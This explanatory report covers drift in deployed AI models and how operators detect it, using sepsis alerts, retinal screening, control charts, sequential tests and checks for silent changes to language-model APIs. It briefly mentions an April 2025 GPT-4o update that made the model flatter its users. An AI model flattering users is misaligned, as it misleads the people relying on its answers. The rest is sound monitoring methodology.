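Finally, an organisation may give the system a new task. Ong and colleagues used a model that worked well on healthy eyes to measure the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, in patients with macular degeneration. In one diseased eye, it mislabelled a large detachment (where one layer had lifted away from the layer below) as the choroid. The model's earlier test results did not apply to these patients, even though the model was no worse than before.

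### How often do models get worse with age?

The best-known figure, that 91% of models degrade, comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets, which made 128 pairs. The models predicted numbers such as flight delays, hospital waiting times, the next day's weather and closing share prices. For each pair, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training the model on a year of data up to a random date and testing it on data from a random later date.

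They divided the squared error on the later data by the squared error at the time of training, so a ratio of 1 means no change. In one analysis they counted a model as accurate while the ratio stayed below 2, which allows the typical error to grow by about 41%, for example from 10 minutes to 14. But they give no cut-off for the 91%, so a reader cannot tell how much worse a model had to become to count as degraded.

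The choice of data also limits what the 91% figure can show. Of the 32 datasets, 15 came from airports and 11 from share prices, so the 128 pairs are far from independent. In some of the patterns that Vela and colleagues describe, errors rise and fall with the seasons, and *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) does not count predictable seasonal change as drift. A recent review, *High Time for Pathology AI*, cautions that the 91% does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

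Vela and colleagues argue that drift in the data cannot fully explain the ageing they observed. They had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, and on one dataset a neural network's error rose sharply after a year while a simpler model stayed accurate. However, if *f* is fixed, the expected error can change only if P(*x*, *y*) changes. Their results are better evidence that changes too small to notice on a graph can make one model much less accurate without affecting another.

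Later studies found very different rates of ageing:

- *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tested a classifier of questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Over 52 weeks without retraining, its chance of ranking a pair of questions correctly fell from about 76% to below 45%, which is worse than a coin toss. Retraining every three months restored much of the loss.
- In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), fraud detectors lost 24% to 30% of their F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of true alarms. Retraining slowed the decline without stopping it. Fraud also became rarer during the study, which would lower the F1 score of an unchanged detector.
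- *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found no general pattern of gradual decline in forecasts of computer use across 16 data series. Some forecasts suddenly became much worse for a few weeks and then recovered.

The veterans' algorithm showed no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Most of its change came with the pandemic.

How quickly a system loses accuracy after release also depends on the type of model. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained many kinds of model on data up to a given date and tested them on later periods, using American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. The models that were most accurate on data from the training period often lost accuracy fastest, because they relied on details that changed over time. Models built on general-purpose pretrained components started with lower accuracy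 but declined more gradually. A buyer who compares products only on a held-out test set from the training period may therefore choose the one that will lose accuracy fastest. But the researchers chose data known to change over decades, so their results are of little use for predicting how soon a particular product will need attention.

### The sepsis alerts of 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score from patients' records and alerts staff when the score is high. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

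In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

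The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept many healthier patients away. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to about 14%. But their absence cannot explain why the number of alerts rose by 43%. Many of the remaining patients were seriously ill with COVID-19, and their records gave high scores.

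The number of alerts does not show whether the model had become less accurate, and Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. The trade publication DHInsights, in *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, attributes the problem to a change in the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, since a fever that once suggested a bacterial infection might now come from the coronavirus. But the additional alerts may have been correct, because more patients were in danger. Even correct alerts could burden overstretched nurses. Wong and colleagues also point out that many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, which may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

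The hospital could pause the alerts without knowing the cause, although the pause also removed any correct warnings that staff would have missed. Deciding how to restart them is harder because the fix depends on the cause. If the patients were sicker, a higher cut-off or more staff might be enough. If the link between fever and sepsis had changed, someone would have to establish which of the new patients had bacterial sepsis and retrain the model on those cases.

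## How is drift detected when correct answers arrive late or never?

The Michigan hospital knew that its sepsis alerts had multiplied, but not whether they had become less accurate. To find out, an operator has to compare a system's outputs with correct answers, which after release may arrive the same day, a year later or never.

### When right answers arrive promptly

A hospital that uses AI to outline organs for radiotherapy gets correct answers quickly, because clinicians correct the outlines before treatment. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* describes a hospital that tracks the size of these corrections on control charts, which are graphs with limits showing how far a measurement normally varies. Clinicians made slightly smaller corrections in routine use than during setup, but the difference was not statistically significant, and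 they had probably taken extra care during setup. Corrections would also shrink if clinicians began to trust the software too much, so the corrected outlines need some checking even though they arrive quickly.

Suppose specialists grade all 100 photographs the retinal clinic takes each day, and the model normally gets about 10% of them wrong. The daily number of errors then varies by chance around 10, with a standard deviation of 3. A common control chart raises an alarm when a day's count is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means 20 or more errors. Lowering the limit to two standard deviations, which means an alarm at 17 or more errors, catches a decline sooner but causes many more false alarms.

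A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence over many days, so it is better at detecting small, lasting changes. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the version that hospitals use to monitor surgeons. The operator chooses a normal error rate, θ₀, and a higher rate worth detecting, θ₁. Each error adds ln(θ₁/θ₀) to the score, and each correct output adds ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), which is negative. The score cannot fall below zero. With rates of 10% and 15%, an error adds 0.41 and a correct output subtracts 0.06. The score therefore tends to fall by about 1.1 per 100 eyes at the normal rate and rise by about 1.2 at the higher rate. The operator raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed level, here just over 6.

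| Chart | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise from 10% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 or more errors in a day | 49 days | 3 days |
| 20 or more errors in a day | about 500 days | 9 days |
| CUSUM | about 500 days | 4 to 5 days |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes a simulated clinic that receives 100 X-rays a day. On day 31, the share of images unlike the training data rose from under 1% to between 2% and 4%. The daily averages approached the limit of a three-standard-deviation chart but did not cross it, whereas a CUSUM chart raised an alarm that day.

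Programmers who work with continuous data streams use similar detectors that adjust themselves. ADWIN, for example, keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when its error rate differs too much from the newer part's. *What Changed?* (2026) describes an attempt to tune four such detectors to raise no false alarms on unchanging artificial data. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting. Page–Hinkley could be tuned to raise none, but it then missed every drift in one group of artificial streams, and ADWIN missed 60% of them. The paper promotes its own detector, so other researchers should repeat the comparison.

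A single score can combine speed and false alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) discusses one:

(average time between false alarms / average time to detection) × (1 − share of drifts missed).

The three charts in the table would score roughly 16, 55 and 110, but the score is undefined for a detector that raises fewer than two false alarms. In the paper, the rankings of detectors also changed depending on which model's errors they monitored.

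Answers that arrive quickly can also mislead because the system itself affects them. If a sepsis alert leads a nurse to start treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the record makes the alert look false. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as a model prevents more harm. Hospitals could avoid the bias by withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients, but that might endanger them.

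### Checking every day without constant false alarms

An ordinary significance test is designed to be used once. At the usual 5% level, an unchanged model has a 5% chance of failing it. If the clinic tests each day's results separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Pooling all results since release does not help if the operator repeats the test after each addition, because every repetition can produce another false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a method meant to have a 10% false alarm rate. The method met that rate when they applied it once, but soon exceeded it when they recalculated the result as data accumulated. An operator can divide a permitted 5% false alarm probability among the checks, for instance in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9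 and so on. The 30th check then has a significance level of about 0.003%, so the operator may miss a real decline for a long time.

Sequential tests allow continual checking without this loss. One way to construct them is through betting, as in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026). Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each photograph that the model's error rate has risen above 10%. The gambler's money grows by half after an error and shrinks by one eighteenth after a correct output. If the error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

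0.1 × 3/2 + 0.9 × 17/18 = 1,

so the bets are fair and the gambler has no expected gain. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) cites the theorem that makes this useful, Ville's inequality. It implies that a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. An operator who raises an alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they look. If the error rate is 15% from the start, the gambler typically reaches £20 after about 250 photographs.

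The CUSUM steps are the logarithms of these multipliers. The logarithm of 3/2, for example, is 0.41. But the CUSUM score cannot fall below zero, whereas the gambler keeps losing money while the model works well. After ten good days, the £1 has typically shrunk to about one fifty-thousandth of a pound. If the error rate then rises to 15%, the gambler needs about nine days to recover the £1. The operator can avoid this delay by starting new tests at intervals, but then has to accept occasional false alarms again.

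Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to ignore harmless drift. Before release, the operator uses the test set to calculate an upper limit for the model's error rate. After release, the operator keeps updating a lower limit for the error rate in use, calculated so that it will probably never exceed the true rate. The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, if the upper limit is 12% and the clinic tolerates an increase of five points, the alarm sounds when the lower limit passes 17%.

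One experiment used distorted images of handwritten digits and set a tolerance of ten points. Of the distortions, only shifting the digits within the image consistently caused an alarm, although people would probably consider it the mildest. The method also works when correct answers arrive late in batches, but then the alarm is late too. If the clinic learns of a missed case of eye disease only at the next annual screening, no statistical method can use that answer sooner.

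In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent method that needs fewer true labels. They combined one true label at each step with 15 labels from another model, and used the true labels to correct that model's average error, as in the prediction-powered inference described earlier for model graders. In one test, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone, about step 500 with the added labels, and about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the added labels. In a similar test with images, a monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm.

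The delays are long partly because the method tracks the average since release. If a model has a 10% error rate for 300 days and a 20% rate after that, its average takes another 300 days to reach 15%. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their experiments, which many hospitals would find too high.

### Watching the inputs

Without right answers, an operator can still check whether the inputs have changed. Banks do this for credit scoring with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each group with a baseline:

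PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*),

where *q* is a group's share in the baseline, *p* is its share now, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose two cameras supply 80% and 20% of the retinal clinic's photographs at release and later supply 50% each. The index is

(0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5/0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.141 + 0.275 = 0.416.

According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), users usually treat a value below 0.1 as no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more as a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. The value for the camera change is above both upper thresholds.

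The effect of this shift on sensitivity depends on how well the model works with each camera. If it catches 93% of diseased eyes with either one, sensitivity stays at 93%. If it catches only 80% with the second camera, overall sensitivity falls from 90.4% to 86.5% (assuming disease is equally common among both cameras' patients). The index is 0.42 in both cases. The wider definition of disease in the earlier example cut sensitivity from 93% to 72% but did not change the photographs, so an index calculated from them would be zero.

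The index can also rise by chance. If a measurement has *k* groups and the operator compares *n* new cases with a large baseline, random variation alone gives an average index of about (*k* − 1)/*n*. For ten groups and 50 cases, that is 0.18, close to the alarm level without any drift. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days without drift, using census records with 14 features and an alarm level of 0.2. With 50 cases a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it did so on 1.6 days on average. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold for multiple tests greatly reduced false alarms from other detectors, but the paper's detailed results list the same numbers with and without it.

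Updating the baseline can hide drift. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* warns that adding new cases to the baseline makes later ones look less unusual. A clinic that adds each month's photographs to its baseline may therefore miss a camera that is slowly losing focus. It should keep the original baseline and replace it only after somebody has checked the model under the new conditions.

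### Comparing the model's outputs

A photograph contains millions of pixel values, and tests that compare so many measurements at once need a lot of data. An operator can instead compare the model's risk scores for recent photographs with its scores at release. One two-sample test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the scores were below 0.1 at release and 50% are now, the gap at 0.1 is ten percentage points. To be significant at the 5% level, the largest gap has to be at least about nine points with 500 photographs in each group, or about 27 points with 50 in each.

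*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of preparing images for such tests, using handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. Testing the classifier's output probabilities worked best overall. Across many simulated changes, it detected 47% with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000, compared with 36% and 72% for testing the raw pixels.

A detected change did not necessarily make the classifier less accurate. In one case, the researchers gave it pictures of objects taken from the opposite side, and the test detected the change but accuracy did not fall. To find out whether a change was harmful, they suggested labelling the new images that differed most from the old ones and checking the classifier's accuracy on those.

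A model's outputs can shift only because the mix of patients has changed. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a CUSUM chart that compares the number of positive outputs with the number expected from patients' age and sex, so an influx of older patients need not cause an alarm. The method cannot show whether an unexpected increase comes from more errors or more disease.

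### Two studies of chest X-rays

Even an operator who has the correct answers can miss real changes in the data. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and during the first wave of COVID-19. They used a model to check the images for 14 findings. Its average ability to rank images with a finding above images without it hardly changed when the pandemic began. A test that combined features of the images with the model's outputs detected the change in the data, though with a delay.

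The stable average does not prove that the model was safe. None of the 14 findings was COVID-19 itself, so the score could not show whether the model recognised the new disease. The correct answers used for scoring came from software that processed radiologists' reports, and a change in patients or reporting could affect that software too. On the other hand, the researchers compared many periods without correcting for repeated tests, which makes false alarms more likely.

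The tests also needed many images. When the researchers artificially raised the share of men, tests on 500 images did not detect even the largest increase, while tests on 4,000 detected increases of 40% or more. With 4,000 images, the tests detected an increase of 5% in patients aged 18 to 35, but the increase had to reach 30% for patients aged 65 and over. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

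*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) separated detection from harm more directly. The researchers applied 30 changes, such as blur and altered brightness, to X-rays and monitored two public classifiers. A test on the classifiers' internal calculations raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then altered the internal numbers only in ways that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places. The internal test raised an alarm in all six trials and the output test in none. The internal test can therefore detect a real change that affects no patient.

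The output measures were also better at predicting how much the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes) would worsen. The average movement in the predicted probabilities gave a good estimate of this. But an internal measure was better at predicting how much worse the models would become at ranking images. Neither classifier had reached the accuracy that the researchers required before the study, although two more accurate models later gave the same main result. All the image changes were artificial, so the percentages do not show how often a hospital's alarms would be harmless.

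### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy without new labels. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. If its confidence matches its accuracy, a model that is 85% confident on average should be right about 85% of the time. But confidence often doesn't match accuracy on unfamiliar data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy with a confidence threshold instead. Suppose the retinal model is right about 90% of the test photographs, and its confidence is above 0.7 for 90% of them. The operator sets the threshold at 0.7 and measures the share of new photographs above it. If that share is only 84% next month, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

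On ImageNet photographs collected in new ways, the better version of this method was wrong by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. An operator would most want a warning when familiar categories contain new kinds of object, such as breeds of dog that were not in the training data. The method did much worse in these cases, with average errors ranging from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

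Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of drift, even with unlimited unlabelled data. To see why, suppose the retinal model flags every photograph that shows a certain kind of spot. At release, 180 of 1,000 photographs have the spot, and later 340 do. The table gives three invented explanations, each consistent with the new photographs.

| | At release | More patients with spots | More disease | Dust on the lens |
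|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a spot | 180 | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| Diseased eyes among them | 90 | 170 | 270 | 90 |
| Photographs without a spot | 820 | 660 | 660 | 660 |
| Diseased eyes among them | 10 | 8 | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 82% | 90% | 74% |

If the clinic is seeing more patients with spots, a spot still means a 50% chance of disease. If disease has become more common, diseased and healthy eyes each look as they did before, but a spot means a 79% chance of disease. If the cause is dust, all the extra spots are on photographs of healthy eyes. A method that receives only the photographs and the model's outputs must give the same estimate in all three situations, so it can be right in at most one.

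An operator therefore needs an assumption about what has changed. They can reweight the old results to match the new mix of photographs if P(*y* given *x*) has stayed the same, or to match the new prevalence if P(*x* given *y*) has. They cannot confirm either assumption from unlabelled photographs, but they could inspect the lens or have specialists grade 50 of the photographs with a spot. They would expect about 25 of the 50 eyes to be diseased if there are more patients with spots, 40 if there is more disease and 13 if the cause is dust.

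### Labelling a small random sample

An operator can also have experts grade a sample of cases at regular intervals. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on ARDA, a system from Google and its sister company Verily that had screened more than 600,000 patients. About once a quarter, the team drew some 400 random images from all uses of the software, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. The study covers 4,537 photographs taken at one group of eye hospitals between 2019 and 2023, which required at least 13,600 gradings.

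Only 146 of these photographs showed severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages. Sensitivity for them was 97.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 92.6% to 99.2%. ARDA graded four of the patients too low, but still high enough for referral. The study excluded images the graders could not agree on, which may have made the result look better.

The pooled figure is reassuring about the whole period but of little use for detecting drift, because the 146 severe cases amount to about eight a quarter. If sensitivity had fallen to 85% for one quarter, the graders would have expected about one misgraded case among the eight, which could easily happen by chance.

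The same problem affects any clinic where disease is rare. A random sample of 400 photographs measures an overall error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. But if 3% of the eyes are diseased, the sample contains only about 12 of them, and the margin of error on a sensitivity of 93% is about 14 points. Reducing it to five points requires about 100 diseased eyes, which means grading about 3,300 photographs. If three specialists each spend a minute on every photograph, they need about 165 hours in total.

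A clinic can get more from its budget by using results it already has. Suppose it photographs 10,000 eyes a year, of which 300 are diseased, and the model catches 279. Specialists examine every flagged eye anyway, so the clinic needs extra gradings only to estimate how many diseased eyes the model missed. In this case there are 21, among 8,751 unflagged eyes. If the clinic grades 1,000 of those at random, it will find only two or three diseased eyes, and its estimate of the total missed will have a margin of error of about 25. It would then struggle to tell a sensitivity of 86% from one near 100%.

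The clinic can use the model's scores to choose which photographs to grade. Suppose 20 of the 21 missed eyes are among the 1,000 unflagged photographs with scores just below the cut-off. The clinic grades 500 of those and 500 of the rest, then weights the results as in importance sampling. The margin falls to about 11 eyes, giving a sensitivity between 90% and 97%. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) reports consistent gains from a related method for a fixed amount of labelling, but the gains shrink when the scores predict errors poorly. The weights must also match the current mix of photographs. If the clinic still gives the first camera a weight of 80% after the cameras' shares become equal, it will report a sensitivity of 90.4% when the true figure is 86.5%. Monitoring the inputs cannot measure accuracy, but it shows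 when the weights need to change.

A clinic can detect a large decline in sensitivity by grading far fewer photographs than it would need to measure sensitivity precisely. In the earlier example of a wider definition of disease, the number of missed eyes among 8,170 unflagged ones rose from 70 to 420. A random sample of 200 unflagged photographs would contain about two missed eyes before the change and about ten after it. If the clinic investigates whenever a sample contains six or more missed eyes, the chance of a false alarm is less than 1% per sample and the chance of detecting the change is more than 90%, provided the graders use the new definition.

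## How can users tell that the model itself has changed?

The retinal clinic can check its own camera and have specialists grade its photographs. A shop whose refund chatbot uses a rented language model has less control, because the model runs on the provider's computers. The shop sends requests to an endpoint, the network address through which the provider serves the model, and gets text back. If the provider changes something behind that address, the shop may find out only when customers start getting the wrong refunds.

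### What can change behind one name

The provider may train the model further, which changes its internal numbers, called weights. It may also save money by storing the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), for example by rounding 0.2374 to 0.24. The system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider adds to every request, can change while the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

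Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, also list changes to retrieval, misuse filters, hardware, serving software and routing (which servers handle a request). Most such changes are ordinary maintenance. Two customers may get different configurations under the same name on the same day, because providers test changes on some users first or apply different rules in different countries.

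A model's name is a poor guide to whether the model has changed. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users but did not change its name. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since introducing it in May 2024. Dated names should be more stable, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine providers it examined offer dated or numbered versions. But only five document a version that users can keep fixed, and only two publish a list of the versions that their general names currently refer to. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one in its safety evaluations.

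Unlike most providers, OpenAI returns a code, `system_fingerprint`, that identifies the configuration behind an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded this code 69,600 times over two months, across six model names. They concluded that no endpoint, even one with a dated name, was stable enough to tie a safety finding to one configuration. However, a new code does not show what changed, and the answers may be as good as before.

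### Why identical requests get different answers

If the shop asks the same question every day, a different answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. A language model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly by chance, and most endpoints give varying answers even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most probable token.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

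An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt because servers group requests into batches, and the programs that do the arithmetic add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. This changes the results only slightly, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so traffic can change a customer's answer. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that this was not the main cause, since a graphics processor that repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. The result did change with the number of requests that the processor handled together.

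Programmers can write the arithmetic so that batch size has no effect, though it usually runs slower. With an ordinary endpoint, a user has to collect many answers and test whether their distribution has changed.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known claim that a commercial language model had deteriorated came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under separate dated names. In one test, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version labelled 97.6% of them correctly and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users who already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse took this as proof.

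Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". They ran both versions on 500 composite numbers (products of smaller whole numbers). The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Even when the March version listed the divisions it needed to do, it didn't carry them out. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt) had changed, but that the test gave no evidence of a lost capability (what it is able to do). They had a similar objection to a coding test, which failed the June version for adding text around its code and never checked whether the code was correct.

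Chen and colleagues revised their paper and tested 500 primes together with 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, which called almost every number composite. The March version did better here than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, probably because the composites were easier. Chen and colleagues drew them from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, while Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30.

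The revised paper also suggests a cause. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters and the June version's about four, so the June version had stopped writing out any steps. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6%. The same thing happened on a counting task with numerical answers, where accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. But GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime-number test rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

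This evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and behaviour, because a model that skips the working may still be able to do it when prompted differently. But they also stressed that a change in behaviour can break a product as thoroughly as a loss of ability. A shop that built its prompts around the March version would have had to rewrite them. The study does not show that OpenAI changed a model silently, since the two versions had different names.

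### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for changes in a model's whole range of answers. The tester needs a reference, which can be a copy of the model run from published weights or a set of earlier answers from the same endpoint. The tester sends the same prompts to both, several times each, and takes pairs of answers to the same prompt. The similarity of a pair is the number of positions at which both answers have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

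*W*₁ + *W*₂ − 2*B*,

where *W*₁ is the average similarity between two reference answers, *W*₂ is the average between two new answers, and *B* is the average between a reference answer and a new one. If all three averages are 12, the distance is zero. If *B* is only 9, new answers resemble the reference answers less than each group resembles itself, and the distance is 6. The tester then works out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

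With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as quantization in a median of 77.4% of attempts. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, even though the test allowed for two common levels of precision. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

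A failed test does not prove that a provider has substituted a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model, even at reputable providers, because their serving software differs. It also finds that the test is much weaker at detecting quantization in smaller models, where the detection rate is usually close to 5%.

If the model mainly takes actions, its wording may be the wrong thing to compare. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of statistic to an agent's choice of tools. The shop could send its chatbot a fixed set of requests and count how often the chatbot calls the refund tool. The count would change if the chatbot started granting refunds more readily, but not if it only became more polite.

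### Fingerprints from a fixed set of prompts

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that repeats such comparisons automatically. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar lists. Together, these lists form the endpoint's fingerprint. Every few hours the system takes a new fingerprint and measures its distance from the first one. It uses a sequential method, related to the betting tests described earlier, to combine the evidence from successive comparisons. After an alarm, the newest fingerprint becomes the baseline.

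In trials on their own server, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the version, the serving software, the numerical precision or the temperature. Nearly every change set off an alarm at the next hourly fingerprint. The exception was a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints to detect.

The results on commercial endpoints were harder to interpret. In November 2025 the system monitored endpoints from several companies that served the same model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. The endpoint run by Moonshot, which created the model, set off no alarms, while almost every fingerprint from DeepInfra did. If a provider spreads requests over different kinds of hardware, its endpoint can look permanently unstable, and another alarm then gives the user little information. An alarm in December was more informative. The provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had switched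 to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some endpoints return the logarithms of the model's highest token probabilities along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues use these to detect changes with very short requests. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. They repeat this *N* times in each of two periods and calculate

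*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *n* is the number of different tokens observed, *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in the earlier period, and *b*ᵢ is its average in the later one. Endpoints return only the top five to 20 tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. In that case, the researchers fill in the lowest value in the reply, because the missing token's value cannot be higher.

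The following example uses invented figures for two tokens and four requests in each period.

| Token | Earlier requests | Average | Later requests | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.20, −1.22, −1.18, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98, −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

*S* is the average of 0.10 and 0.20, or 0.15. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester uses a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, and any other division of the eight requests into two groups of four should give a similar value of *S*. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the actual one and the same one with the labels swapped give a value as high as 0.15, because every other division mixes earlier and later requests and brings the averages closer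 together. The *p*-value is therefore 2/70, or about 3%, which is below the usual 5% limit. With more requests, there are too many divisions to try all of them, so the tester uses a random selection.

The probabilities carry far more information than the text. In this example, the probability of "It" rises from 30% to 37%. Someone who saw only the chosen tokens would need roughly 800 replies from each period for an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

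Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The costs are for hourly checks of one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Chance of scoring a changed model above an unchanged one | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a benchmark | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 67.0% | $146 |

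The top two methods are equally accurate to within the margin of error, but one costs far less. The cheaper method could often detect a single step of additional training. It was less successful at detecting LoRA, a common way of adapting a model that changes its weights much less.

Because the test cost so little, the researchers could check 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the previous 24, and counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The shift in the table above, with an *S* of 0.15, would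 not have counted, so the researchers probably missed many small changes.

The researchers also could not confirm the 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. At least one suspected change looks superficial, because the tokens' spelling changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

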